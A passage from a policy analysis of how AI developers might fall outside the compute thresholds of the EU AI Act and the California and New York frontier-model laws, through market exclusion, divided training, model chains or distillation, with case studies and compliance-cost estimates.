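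The Supreme Court made both harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the sale of pork from closely confined pigs. The opinion in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, excerpted in Reason's *Pork Producers* (2023), holds that companies selling in several states must normally comply with the laws of each. This supports applying California's AI act to a developer that sells there, but offers much less support for applying it to one that doesn't. California's act, unlike New York's, has no clause excluding developers that don't sell in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) suggests that New York's clause could help its act survive a challenge.

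The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) argues that challenges to state AI laws are generally weak. In the early days of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material because publishers couldn't tell which readers were in the state. Companies can now locate their users and adapt a service state by state, so one state's rules no longer determine what users elsewhere receive.

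That argument only partly applies to the frontier laws, because a company can't protect a model's weights from theft in only one state, the way it can switch off a feature for users there. However, the laws mostly require large developers to publish their safety practices and follow them, and one set of documents can largely serve every state. A court would have to find this burden "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, which seems unlikely.

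Critics of the state laws see more room for a challenge. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that some state laws may violate the doctrine because AI involves interstate commerce far more than older technologies did. Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* also objects to the laws' effects beyond state borders, but it promotes a different doctrine and acknowledges that *Ross* narrowed the existing one. This suggests that even some opponents doubt the existing doctrine would be enough.

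The federal government may bring such a case. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in January 2026 the department announced a task force to do so. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act might face opposition as a result. The Harvard essay argues that an executive order can't displace state law without authority from Congress. A developer might therefore escape the state laws through a court ruling or a federal statute, but moving its training wouldn't make either more likely.

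### Keeping a model out of the EU

Even if a developer sells a model only to American customers, one of them might build it into a product and sell that product in Europe. The European Commission's guidelines treat the model as placed on the EU market once the product is on sale or in use there, so that every general-purpose model used in the EU has to comply with the Act.

The original developer is the model's provider, and must comply, unless it has told its customers "in a clear and unequivocal way" that the model may not be distributed or used in the EU, including as part of products meant for the EU. In that case, the firm that brings the model into the EU becomes the provider.

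Suppose a developer trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP and licenses it to an American software firm, which builds it into an accounting program and sells that in Germany. If the licence doesn't mention the EU, the developer has all the systemic-risk duties, even though it never dealt with a European customer. If the licence clearly forbids use in the EU, the software firm has those duties instead. The firm would be in breach of its licence, and it would have to document how the model was made, summarise the training data and assess systemic risks for a model it didn't train, using information that the developer may refuse to share. A sensible firm would choose another model, so a clear exclusion should keep the developer's model out of the EU in most cases.

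However, the EU's Court of Justice could reject this rule in the guidelines. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A software firm that only builds an existing model into its product has arguably neither developed the model nor had it developed. If the Court rejected the rule, a firm might bring an excluded model into the EU and leave nobody with the provider's duties.

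Excluding the EU also affects models below 10^25 FLOP. To qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone obtain the model without unfair discrimination, such as by country of origin. A licence that excludes Europeans presumably wouldn't qualify. The developer loses little, since it has left the EU market anyway, but a firm that imports the model into the EU couldn't use the exemptions.

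### Meta's Llama models

Since releasing Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Meta has not licensed its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, recorded that the models' Hugging Face pages also blocked downloads from the EU. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same licence restriction for the models released in April 2025.

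The restriction doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains the models, and Meta tells companies based outside the EU that they may distribute such products in the EU. An American company can therefore build a product on Llama 4 and sell it in France, even though a French start-up can't build on the model.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 probably don't free it from the AI Act's duties. The Commission's rule requires a developer to clearly exclude use in the EU, including use inside other companies' products, and Meta expressly allows its model to be used in such products there. If an American company sells a product containing Llama 4 in the EU, Meta would be the model's provider. Meta may not have anticipated this result, because it wrote the terms before the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025.

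The compute threshold is an even less likely motive. The restriction depends on whether a model can process images, not on how much compute Meta used to train it. Meta includes the restriction in the terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4, but not for Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. The largest Llama 3.1 model handles only text and took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have withheld that model first.

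The clause contains no explanation. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that the European regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Axios reported that the problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and not the AI Act. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* attributed the later exclusion to the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements, but this was the outlet's inference and not a statement by Meta. Even if the inference was right, many of those requirements apply to all general-purpose models, so Meta would have had a reason to exclude the EU even if it had trained the models with far less than 10^25 FLOP.

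### Tencent's Hunyuan models and other cases

Tencent's exclusion is broader. The licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, released in September 2025, opens with a notice that it doesn't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). The same notice appears in the licences for Hunyuan 3D 2.0 (January 2025) and the video generator HunyuanVideo (December 2024).

The notice gives no reason, but the EU threshold is a poor explanation for it. The notice also names the UK and South Korea, which aren't subject to the AI Act, and Tencent used it eight months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. Tencent's community licence also covers a language model with only 7 billion parameters, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan*. Under the 6 × P × D formula, a dense model of that size would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach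 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the 36 trillion in the Commission's example. Privacy or copyright law might explain the choice of countries better, though the notice contains no evidence for either.

Tencent's exclusion also shows the limits of relying on a licence. In *Hunyuan License*, a post on a forum for AI image software, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the EU could use HunyuanVideo or publish videos made with it. The clause evidently deterred at least one careful user, but a notice doesn't stop a download. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU as placing it on the market. A developer that leaves the files open to everyone therefore has a weaker claim to have stayed out of the EU market than one that also blocks European downloads, as Meta did.

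Competition law has also delayed AI products. In June 2024, Apple said it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to let rival products work with theirs. It began offering them on iPhones in the EU in spring 2025. Apple objected to opening its devices to competitors, so the compute used to train its models was irrelevant.

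### Companies with no assets in the EU

The AI Office can easily take enforcement action against Meta. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 names an Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for European customers, so the company has a legal presence in the EU and presumably assets there. Collecting a fine from a developer with no office or bank account in the EU would be much harder. The AI Office could contact the developer's authorised representative, but the representative may not hold any of the developer's money. If the developer refused to pay, the Commission would need help from courts in the developer's own country, and courts don't usually collect another government's fines.

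The stronger sanction is loss of the EU market. A company that sells API access there would lose that income if it had to withdraw its model. This threat means little to a developer that gives its weights away, because European users may already have thousands of copies that nobody can recall. A foreign developer of free models with no assets or sales in the EU therefore has little to fear from ignoring the Act. Ignoring it would be a breach of the law rather than arbitrage, but it would weaken the rules in a similar way.

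The states have the same difficulty with foreign companies and fewer enforcement tools. California's act relies mainly on civil penalties and doesn't let the state order a model off the market. New York enforces its disclosure requirement with only a small daily fine.

### Whether companies adapt or leave

A common argument is that a large market's rules spread beyond its borders. Companies would rather comply than lose the customers, and they often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to maintain separate products. When the market is the EU, people call this the Brussels effect. TSMP makes a similar claim about California, predicting that its decisions will spread through supply chains and product standards long before other legislatures copy them. But most of the leading developers are already in California and not in the EU, so California's influence is weak evidence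 that market size alone would keep companies in the EU market.

The likely cost of compliance favours staying in the EU market. The Future Society estimates that cost at roughly 1% for somewhat smaller models. If the same share holds above the EU threshold, a developer that spends $139 million on chip rental would pay about $1.4 million to comply, which modest European sales would cover. Much of the work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or securing its weights, also protects users everywhere.

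The argument for leaving rests more on the risk of fines. If a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion earned only €200 million of it in the EU, the maximum fine of €600 million would equal three years of its European revenue. A cautious board might decide the market wasn't worth that risk, especially while the rules were untested. But the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum for a first mistake, and most leading developers have much larger European businesses than the company in this example.

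Meta's and Tencent's decisions are consistent with both arguments. Each company withheld models that were free to download, so it gave up little direct income by excluding Europeans. A company that sells subscriptions or API access would lose its European revenue from the model for as long as it was unavailable there. Delaying a launch loses less revenue than a permanent exit and also postpones the duties, but a developer that waits six months may launch in Europe with a model that competitors have already surpassed.

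Withholding a model from the EU would spare a developer the most work if the model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. In that range, the EU's systemic-risk duties are the only ones of their kind, and a developer that stays out of Europe avoids them entirely. Above 10^26, a large developer must still assess catastrophic risks and report them publicly under California's law, so leaving the EU removes only part of the work. In either case, the developer gives up one of the world's largest markets, which is expensive for any company that charges for its models.

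## Whether dividing training among firms, runs or models avoids the threshold

A developer could also try to divide training so that no single run, firm or model reaches a threshold. Splitting it into stages or across several data centres doesn't work, because the laws add the parts together. Dividing it among independent firms avoids the threshold on the text of California's law, and partly avoids it in the EU. Replacing one large model with several small ones, or distilling a large model into a small one, also leaves gaps in the laws' coverage. A company might be able to divide training among its own subsidiaries in California, but that depends on a reading of the law that no court has tested.

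### One developer

The EU, California and New York all add a developer's later training to the original run. The European Commission treats all of it as part of one model's lifecycle. Under an earlier draft of its guidelines, a company's changes to its own model could have created a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The final guidelines removed that possibility.

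California's vetoed SB 1047 might not have added later training to the original total, as SB 53 does. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the starting model had already been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9×10^25 FLOP, called the next 2×10^25 fine-tuning, and stayed outside the law. Under SB 53, the two add up to 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model.

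The EU rule is less clear when a developer makes several variants of one base model. If the base took 7×10^24 FLOP and each of five specialised variants took another 1.5×10^24, each variant's total is 8.5×10^24, but the developer has used 1.45×10^25 altogether. Under the lifecycle rule, all five seem to count as the same model, which suggests adding up all the compute. But the Commission's counting rule covers only compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and training a medical variant adds nothing to a coding variant's capabilities. The counting rule is more specific, so the right total for each variant is probably 8.5×10^24.

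Splitting a training run across several data centres does not avoid the threshold. If three centres each perform 4×10^25 operations in training one model, its total is 1.2×10^26. If different organisations own the centres, it is harder to determine who the developer is. In the EU, it is usually the coordinator of the consortium, or else the consortium itself. California has no such rule, though a coordinator that designs and directs the run has most plausibly "trained" the model.

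### Companies under one owner

California's act combines the revenue of affiliated companies but not their compute. In the copy of the act's definitions at Counsel Stack, a legal database, the $500 million revenue test applies to a developer "together with its affiliates". The definition of a frontier developer omits that phrase and requires that the person itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold.

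If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7×10^25 FLOP and a sister company adds 4×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.1×10^26, but neither company has used more than 10^26. Under a literal reading of the act, neither is a frontier developer. Courts often assume that a legislature that uses a phrase in one definition and omits it from another did so on purpose, which supports this reading. But a parent company that pays for and directs both stages has arguably trained the model itself, and courts sometimes disregard a corporate structure that exists only to escape a law.

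SB 1047 would have left less room for this argument because, in AGORA's text of the bill, "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions doesn't include "person". New York's amended act defines the term and uses the same words about acting in concert, according to the New York State Senate. Two subsidiaries that carry out one training plan fit that description well, so New York would probably treat them as a single developer that used 1.1×10^26 FLOP.

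The EU also leaves little room to avoid the threshold by splitting training among companies in the same group. Its lifecycle rule counts training that another company does on the original developer's behalf, which would normally include training by a sister company under the group's plan. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the model's weights an important factor.

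A company can also buy a finished model instead of training one. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature first passed, a buyer that acquired all intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the developer's duties. The amended act has no such clause, and neither does California's. A company with $10 billion in revenue could therefore buy a frontier model from an independent start-up without becoming a frontier developer, because it didn't train the model. The start-up would remain a frontier developer, but it would have only the lighter duties if its revenue was below $500 million. If the company bought the start-up itself, the two would be affiliates and the revenue test would combine their revenues.

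### The one-third rule for independent firms

Many firms build on models that other companies have released. The AI Act doesn't specify when such a firm, known as a downstream modifier, takes on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier does so only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

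Under the formula 6 × P × D, whether a modifier exceeds the limit for a model of fixed size depends on how much training data it adds. If the original developer trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion to exceed the limit. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledged that few firms would currently exceed the limit.

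A firm that exceeds the limit must document only its changes to the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that the Act already requires developers to share some information with firms that build on their models, but this need not include the compute total. If a modifier can neither find out the figure nor estimate it, the guidelines replace the relative limit with a fixed one:

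| Original model | Fixed limit | Example if the modifier knew the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | 3.3×10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) | 2×10^25 for a model of 6×10^25 |
| Without systemic risk | 3.3×10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) | 3×10^24 for a model of 9×10^24 |

The fixed limit is six times stricter in the first example and 90 times stricter in the second, so a modifier has good reason to ask for the figure or work it out.

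*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), a guide by compliance professionals, argues that the one-third test may miss changes that take little compute but greatly alter a model's risk. For example, a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A firm that makes such a change could still become the provider under the Commission's general test of significant change, but that test has no numerical threshold for the firm to check against. The guide also says it is unclear what a firm must do when it modifies an older model whose original developer has until August 2027 to comply.

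Firms may also choose their methods to avoid meeting such a test. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company using a high-risk AI system, a separate category in the Act, might adapt it with text prompts instead of fine-tuning. The company could then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same.

A firm could try to split a large modification into several small ones. The guidelines don't explicitly require firms to add these up, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises them to track successive changes because together they could create a new model. A firm that twice added 1.9×10^25 FLOP to a model of 6×10^25 would have a weak case for treating the additions separately.

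### A chain of three firms

Suppose Firm A trains an open-weight model with 6×10^25 FLOP. Firm B downloads it and adds 1.9×10^25, and Firm C then adds 2.6×10^25 to B's version. The table shows the one-third limit for each firm, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Firm | Compute added | Running total | Limit based on the model it received | Limit based on A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
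| B | 1.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.63 | 2.0 |

The final model took 1.05×10^26 FLOP, which is above the US threshold, although each addition used less than a third of the compute of the model it built on.

In the EU, A is the provider of a model with systemic risk, because A alone used more than 10^25 FLOP. B doesn't become a provider, because its added compute is below the one-third limit. C is also just below the limit if B's version counts as the "original" model, but if A's model does, C is well above the limit and must meet the systemic-risk duties itself. The second reading fits the guidelines slightly better, since B's changes were too small to give the model a new provider. Under that reading, the firms could still avoid the limit by adding another firm to the chain. If B, C and a fourth firm each added 1.9×10^25 FLOP, none would exceed a third of A's compute, and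 the total would reach 1.17×10^26.

The chain could still fail the Commission's general test. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law in which a model's loss, or prediction error, is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.15. They calculate that 14.4% more compute lowers the loss by 2%, which they take as the smallest reliable improvement. By the same formula, B's addition lowers it by about 4%, and B's and C's together by about 8%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the formula assumes that the model grows along with its data. Even so, the Commission could argue that C had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

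If C isn't a provider, A still has to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its own model. The Commission's reason for the one-third rule implies that A should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But A may not know that C exists, and nobody would have to evaluate the model C releases.

California's law has a larger gap. The final model is probably a frontier model, because its training took more than 10^26 operations in total. But a frontier developer must itself have used that much compute, and each of the three firms used less (6×10^25, 1.9×10^25 and 2.6×10^25). On the most natural reading, none of them is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report incidents.

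The state could argue that C's total should include earlier training by others, because the act counts "the original training run" and changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". But a strict reading would add together only A's original run and C's own changes, which come to 8.6×10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^26, the state would also need to include B's contribution, although B is neither the original developer nor C.

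New York's act has the same definitions but also has wording on persons acting in concert. If the three firms planned the chain together, New York could therefore treat them as one developer that used 1.05×10^26 FLOP. If B and C only downloaded open weights, they did not act in concert, and no firm is a frontier developer under New York's act either. Coordination would also weaken the firms' position in the EU, where the Commission could treat B and C as working on A's behalf. California's text has no express rule for coordinated or uncoordinated chains.

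The same gap affects firms that modify a model already above the US threshold. Suppose a firm uses 7×10^25 FLOP to modify another company's model, which was trained with 2×10^26 FLOP. In the EU, the firm becomes a provider because it used more than one third of the original model's training compute, or about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. In California, it isn't a frontier developer because it used less than 10^26 FLOP itself. SB 1047 would have covered this firm under its rule on fine-tuning.

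### A chain across the EU threshold

Two firms can together train a model past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP without either having to notify the Commission. Suppose Firm A trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and Firm B modifies it with another 2.5×10^24, for a total of 1.15×10^25. A's model is below the threshold. B's addition is less than 3×10^24 FLOP, a third of A's compute, so B doesn't become a provider under the one-third test.

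If A had done the extra training itself, the lifecycle rule would have counted the same total of 1.15×10^25 FLOP, and A would have had to notify. If B had added 3.5×10^24 FLOP, B would have become the provider of a model with 1.25×10^25 FLOP, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights. The gap therefore exists only when an independent firm adds less than a third of the original model's compute to a model just below the threshold. For one such addition to bring the total above 10^25 FLOP, the original model must have taken more than 7.5×10^24 FLOP.

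If B can't find out or estimate A's compute, the fixed limit of 3.3×10^22 FLOP applies. B's addition is 75 times that limit, so B becomes a provider, but it can't tell whether the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

For models without systemic risk, the one-third test also uses a narrower count that includes only compute that directly updates parameters. The example assumes that all the compute did so. If A had used 2×10^24 of its 9×10^24 to generate training data, only 7×10^24 would count for this test. The limit would fall to 2.3×10^24, and B's 2.5×10^24 would exceed it.

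The guidelines leave this gap, but the Commission could still rely on its general test of significant change. The EU's Court of Justice, which isn't bound by the guidelines, could also find that B is the provider because it developed a model and released it under its own name.

### Cursor's Composer models

In one well-documented case, two firms each did part of a model's training with no apparent attempt to avoid a threshold. Cursor, an American company that makes AI coding tools, released the model, Composer 2, in March 2026. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot described the arrangement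 as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

If the base accounted for a quarter, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third limit. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85% for Composer 2.5, which was released in May and built on the same version of Kimi. That is almost six times Moonshot's compute. Cursor was answering criticism that it had not disclosed the base model, so it had a reason to emphasise its own contribution. But the one-third rule would still apply unless Cursor's share was far lower than it said. If Cursor offers these models in the EU and they count as general-purpose, Cursor is their provider. It could argue that a coding model does too narrow a range of tasks to count as general-purpose, though the Commission counts code as text.

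Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 13 trillion tokens would take 2.5×10^24 FLOP under the 6 × P × D formula. If that is a quarter of Composer 2's compute, the total is 10^25 FLOP, so any more training data for Kimi would put Composer 2 above the EU threshold. Cursor's own share would reach 10^26 FLOP only if Moonshot had used about 174 trillion tokens, which is implausible. Composer 2 is therefore very unlikely to make Cursor a frontier developer in California, but it could well be above the EU threshold.

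No firms are publicly known to have divided training among themselves in order to stay below a threshold.

### Several models working together

As written, the EU rules would also let a company avoid the threshold by training ten models with 9×10^24 FLOP each and using software to send each task to the most suitable one. The ten would take 9×10^25 FLOP in total, but none would reach the EU threshold on its own. The Commission adds up compute when a developer combines models' weights, but here the weights stay separate. The Act's test for high-impact capabilities also applies to a model, not to the product built around it.

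California's law is less clear because it defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs from its input. Twelve models of 10^25 FLOP each, linked by software, arguably form one such system with a total of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. But the act also refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which suggests a single model. A court would probably prefer that narrower reading, but none has considered the question.

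*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) explains why the law has this ambiguity. Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents, and found that most official definitions derive from the OECD's. Definitions of "AI system" are common, but definitions of "AI model" are scarce and often depend on how a system is defined. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as its interface. Under these definitions, ten separately trained models in one system would most naturally still count as ten models, and a compute threshold would apply to each.

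Ten small models don't automatically match one large model, because software that chooses among them can only use abilities that at least one of them has. A company can improve small models' answers by letting them work longer on each one or make many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 99% of training compute, within limits. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26. The laws don't count compute used only to answer customers. But each answer would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, so this would make sense only for a small number of valuable tasks.

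Merging models from several firms can also produce a model above the threshold with no provider responsible for it. Suppose two firms each download the same model of 7×10^24 FLOP and add 2×10^24 FLOP of training, and an outsider averages the two sets of weights. As in the earlier merging example, the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP if the shared base counts once. But averaging takes almost no compute, so the outsider is far below the one-third limit and becomes a provider only if the merge significantly changes the model.

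### Distillation and the clause New York removed

Distillation divides training between a large teacher model and a small student that learns from it. The teacher's training compute doesn't count toward the student's total in the EU, and probably doesn't in California or New York, so a student can have much of a frontier model's ability while staying far below either threshold.

New York's legislature tried to prevent this in the RAISE Act. An early version, published by the State Senate, treated every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little it cost. The version passed in June 2025 added the $5 million minimum mentioned earlier. It defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

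Even this version had gaps. A developer could argue that a student clearly weaker than its teacher lacked equivalent capabilities, or that reinforcement learning in which the teacher only graded answers wasn't supervised learning. The teacher itself also had to exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, so the clause didn't cover a model distilled from another distilled model.

The clause also did little to cover outside firms, because the act's duties applied only to large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled another company's frontier model for $6 million would have made a frontier model, but it would have needed 17 of them to pass $100 million and become a large developer. The clause therefore mainly covered small models made by companies that had already trained large ones.

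The amendment that removed the clause was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState reports that it replaced much of the act with California's text. The amendment's findings don't mention distillation, so legislators probably dropped the clause because they were adopting California's definitions, not because they had decided that distilled models were safe.

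Suppose a company distils a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP into a student trained with 5×10^24. At the rental price used earlier, the student's compute costs about $7 million, so the original RAISE Act would have covered the student if its abilities were similar to the teacher's. Under the amended act and California's law, the student isn't a frontier model. The company is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but its framework and risk summaries don't have to cover the student.

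In the EU, the student is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but the Commission could argue that it is part of the teacher's lifecycle. The guidelines define a model broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If so, a company's own student would count as having systemic risk because its teacher does. This argument is untested, and it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision to exclude the teacher's compute from the student's total.

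That argument wouldn't apply to an independent firm that trains a student model on answers from another company's model. The firm has made its own model, so only its own compute counts, including any it must attribute to generating private data. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, and they suggest that reusing models can reduce compute by as much as tenfold. A student model trained just below the EU threshold could therefore match an ordinary model of 2.4×10^25 FLOP with a 60% saving, or one of almost 10^26 with a tenfold saving.

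## Evidence that developers adjust their training to stay below a threshold

No developer is publicly known to have shortened a training run to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and no published study appears to have searched the compute data for such cases. The data are so sparse and imprecise that a search would probably find little. It is easier to work out what a developer could gain by staying below a threshold and to look at how companies have behaved at other regulatory limits.

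### What compliance costs

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models. It covers five extra staff for internal evaluations, a set of external evaluations, and technical documentation with a quality management system. It assumes that the staff work three months on a model of 10^24 FLOP and that each tenfold increase in compute adds a third to that time. The documentation costs a flat €360,000.

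| Training compute (FLOP) | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The shares are small partly because the investment includes buying chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. Renting enough chips for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the 16-bit rate used earlier. If the developer also pays the study's figure of €41 million for a year of staff, compliance is a little under 2% of the total (treating a euro as a dollar).

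The Future Society is too confident in calling its cost estimates an upper bound. Its reason is that it priced the European Parliament's draft, the strictest text then under negotiation, but the estimates omit incident reporting and the protection of model weights, both of which the final Act requires. They also omit the cost of delay. The study allows four months for internal evaluation at 10^25 FLOP, and if the release had to wait that long, the lost sales could easily exceed the salaries.

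Neither the European Commission nor the companies seem to have published a cost estimate for these duties. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment instead estimated the cost of paperwork for high-risk AI systems, at roughly €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation. The Future Society based its own documentation estimate on those figures.

The only estimate of compliance costs for New York's RAISE Act is rough and covers the bill as it stood in June 2025. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost between $214,000 and $562,000, or at most 0.4% of the $139 million cost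 of renting chips for 10^26 FLOP. The bill then required third-party audits, which the amended act doesn't, so the present cost is probably lower. But guesses by language models are weak evidence, and an earlier analysis from AEI, the think tank that published Rinehart's article, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable".

The leading developers would do some of this work anyway. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information for internal use, which makes it cheaper to disclose. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), went further in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. They took the fact that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had signed the EU's code of practice as proof that developers can meet such duties. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the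 signatures, because a company already above 10^25 FLOP has to comply somehow, and the code is the most obvious way to do it.

As the economist Mulligan (2013) explains, companies presumably don't change their size to escape rules that nobody enforces or that require what they already do. By that reasoning, the EU threshold gave developers little reason to limit their training compute before August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began, and California's threshold gives the largest developers little reason to do so now.

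### Who could gain by staying below

Training with less compute produces a weaker model. The table applies Pistillo and Villalobos's scaling law to developers that stop at 10^25 FLOP instead of completing a larger planned run.

| Planned compute (FLOP) | Increase in prediction error from stopping at 10^25 | Chip rental saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14×10^25 | 2% | $2 million |
| 2×10^25 | 11% | $14 million |
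| 3×10^25 | 18% | $28 million |

The first developer gives up 2% of its training, a barely measurable loss, and saves about €1 million in compliance costs. The third developer saves the same amount but gives up two thirds of its training. It had presumably judged that training to be worth $28 million, so saving another €1 million is unlikely to change its mind. Avoidance therefore makes the most sense for models planned slightly above a threshold.

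Staying below the threshold also makes more sense for small firms, because the compliance cost hardly depends on the developer's size. A cost of €1 million is 2% of turnover for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, and the start-up may have no safety team to do the work. Small firms are also less likely to be competing to build the most capable model. If any developers are limiting their training compute to avoid the threshold, they are probably small firms that would otherwise use a little over 10^25 FLOP.

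A leading developer near 10^26 FLOP has much less to gain from staying below the threshold. It might save half a million dollars in compliance on a run that costs $139 million in chip rental alone, and it would give its rivals an advantage. A more plausible candidate for staying below is a large company from another industry, with revenue above $500 million, that is training its first model of this size. Above the threshold, it would have to write a safety framework from scratch and, from 2028, pay for Illinois's annual audit. Stopping at 9×10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1×10^26 would raise the model's prediction error by only about 3%. But if the company sells the model in Europe, EU law already requires it to evaluate the model and assess its risks, which covers much of what the states require.

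Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that developers might stop training at a threshold, leaving their models more error-prone and biased than they would be with further training. They give no example of this. Such a result would be perverse for a safety law, since the training a developer cut could include safety training.

### French firms with 49 employees

Economists can detect this kind of avoidance by counting cases on either side of a threshold. The number of cases should change smoothly with size if nobody reacts to the rule, so an excess just below the threshold and a shortage just above it suggest that some do. This pattern is called bunching.

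The best-known example is in France. According to the American Economic Association, a firm there with 50 or more employees must organise and fund a works council, report more detailed statistics to the government, and overcome more obstacles to lay people off. The number of firms peaks at 49 employees and drops at 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used this pattern and data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the rules cost. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, in which each doubling of size reduces the number of firms by a constant proportion. The further the actual number of firms departs from that curve around 50 employees, the more the rules must cost, because a firm will give up only so much growth to avoid a given expense.

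They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The rules cost the economy 3.4% of GDP with France's partly rigid wages, and would have cost 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and small firms gained. Later research, summarised by the Cato Institute, found that the share of firms holding patents falls sharply just below 50 employees, apparently because firms that expect to stop growing have less reason to innovate.

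Another possible explanation for at least part of the peak is that some firms misstate their numbers to get around the law. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) examine this question in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. A firm that reports 49 employees but has 53 has not held back its growth.

The French case shows that ordinary administrative duties can change how large firms choose to become, even without a ban, but the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. The French rules act like a tax on every worker, so their cost rises as the firm grows and recurs every year. The EU's duties cost about €1 million for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and only €1.4 million for one trained with ten times the compute. A developer well above the threshold therefore has almost nothing to gain by shrinking its model to get below it.

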